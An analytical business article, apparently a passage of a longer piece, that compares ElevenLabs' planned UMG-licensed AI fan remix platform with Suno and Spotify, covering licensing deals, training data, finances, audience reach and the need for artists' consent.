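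Suno used more than licensed music to develop v6. Its generator produces two versions of each song, and the company records which one the user prefers. It used these preferences to teach its models what people enjoy. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Warner chose which of its music to provide for training. Kobalt's songwriters, by contrast, could each decide whether ElevenLabs trained on their work.

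Warner, BMG and Believe probably contributed unequal amounts to the first release of Suno's v6, which was described as "developed with" all three. Believe announced its deal only the day before the release and said that participating artists' music would be included. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding BMG's music. Warner had settled with Suno ten months earlier, so it had far more time to supply recordings.

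Suno withdrew its earlier models on the same day, as it had agreed to in the Warner settlement, according to The Next Web. A company that licenses music only after building a business on unlicensed recordings may have to replace products its customers already use. ElevenLabs has no known obligation to do so.

Suno started by training a general song generator on licensed music and plans to add features based on individual artists later. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, described these features as "opt-in experiences built around individual artists", which sounds much like ElevenLabs' planned fan platform. ElevenLabs' agreement with UMG starts with individual artists' songs, and neither company has revealed whether the agreement allows any training.

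If Suno and ElevenLabs both succeed, fans may have to use Suno for some Warner artists and ElevenLabs for some UMG artists. Neither service could combine artists from both labels without another licence. Television viewers accept that a programme is often available on only one service, but music listeners are used to finding nearly everything in one app, so a remix service with only one major label could seem incomplete to them. Spotify is in a better position because its subscribers will keep using it for ordinary listening whatever songs its remix tool covers.

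### ElevenLabs' advantages

ElevenLabs knows more about synthetic voices than most of its competitors in music, which should help with the least familiar part of the fan platform, its "personalized vocal experiences". The company has spent years on problems such as accents, pronunciation and keeping a cloned voice consistent, and its celebrity marketplace has given it some practice handling approval requests. The advantage may not last, because Spotify's tool may also let fans hear a song in another artist's voice. A product that converts speech well also won't necessarily produce good singing.

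Developers at Meta, Epic Games and Salesforce use ElevenLabs' voice technology, and Deutsche Telekom and Revolut run voice agents on its platform, according to Music Business Worldwide. Forbes estimated that ElevenLabs made a profit of $116 million in 2025. Because it has these business customers, the company could afford to run the fan platform at a loss for a while, or wait for more artists before launching it.

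Suno has less business outside music to fall back on than ElevenLabs does. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, when it raised $400 million. ElevenLabs' September valuation was about four times as high, but most of the difference reflects its work in speech and customer service. Customers for those services won't bring many music fans to the platform. ElevenLabs may even find the platform easier to abandon if it disappoints, because the company's main business is voice agents.

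ElevenLabs benefits more clearly from not having been sued by a major label. It did not have to negotiate with UMG under threat of damages, retire a popular model or take features away from paying customers. It can set the rules for the fan platform before anyone joins. Artists may also find it easier to work with a company that their label has never accused of copying their recordings. However, the voice actors' and journalists' claims could worry singers more than an ordinary copyright dispute would.

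### What could hold ElevenLabs back

ElevenLabs has a much smaller presence in music than its main competitors. The Citizen's *Spotify, Universal strike deal for fan AI remixes* described Suno and Udio as the two dominant AI music apps and Spotify as their new competitor. Suno has about 100 million users and Spotify more than 700 million. When ElevenLabs relaunched ElevenMusic, it publicised a figure of 4,000 artists, which covers people supplying songs, not listeners.

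A small audience is a bigger problem for a remixing platform than for many other AI tools. Someone who uses ElevenLabs to narrate a training video needs only the finished audio, but a fan who makes a remix usually wants other fans to hear it. Spotify can offer that audience immediately, while ElevenLabs will have to build one or persuade UMG to let remixes leave the platform. UMG's promotion could help, since a singer who posts her favourite fan version can reach millions of people in a day.

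ElevenLabs is also late. Suno and Udio were already well known when it entered music, and UMG signed with Udio, Klay and Spotify first. This would matter more if one of those companies already had a popular service built on UMG's hits, but none had a confirmed launch by early December. ElevenLabs could still launch while fans are deciding which tools they like.

That chance could shrink quickly once Spotify launches its tool, which the Financial Times reported it might unveil around the Grammy Awards on 7 February 2027. Bernstein analyst Ian Moore estimates that 7% to 8% of Spotify's American subscribers could be paying for the add-on by the end of 2028, according to *Spotify could make Premium subscribers pay $5 more a month* (Sharma, 2026). These subscribers would probably include many of the fans most willing to pay for remixes. To attract them, ElevenLabs would need to offer something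 better than Spotify's tool, such as more convincing voices or finer control over the music.

ElevenLabs' most serious weakness, which Spotify shares, is its dependence on artists' consent. In November, Spotify's finance chief, Christian Luiga, told investors that the company believed its remix tool was finished but still needed artists to agree, according to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an*. He gave no launch date. He said that starting with too few acts would make the product poor, and that the labels would have to answer questions about how many had agreed.

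In August, Söderström had said that Spotify did not need deals with every major label before launching, and did not expect every artist to join. Luiga's remarks are consistent with this, but show that a UMG licence gives a service access to the label, not yet to a useful catalogue. Luiga said that UMG was working to persuade artists, that the idea was new to them, and that he expected the change to take a long time.

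ElevenLabs may find it harder than Spotify to persuade artists to take part. Artists already depend on Spotify for listeners and income, which gives them a reason to take its request seriously, and ElevenLabs can offer neither at first. But some artists may prefer a smaller, separate service where fan versions don't appear beside their originals. UMG's current work for Spotify could also help, because an artist who has agreed to one remix tool may need less persuading to try another. If many stars refuse even Spotify, ElevenLabs could lack enough songs to launch, despite having a good voice model, long-term funding and a licence from the world's largest record company.
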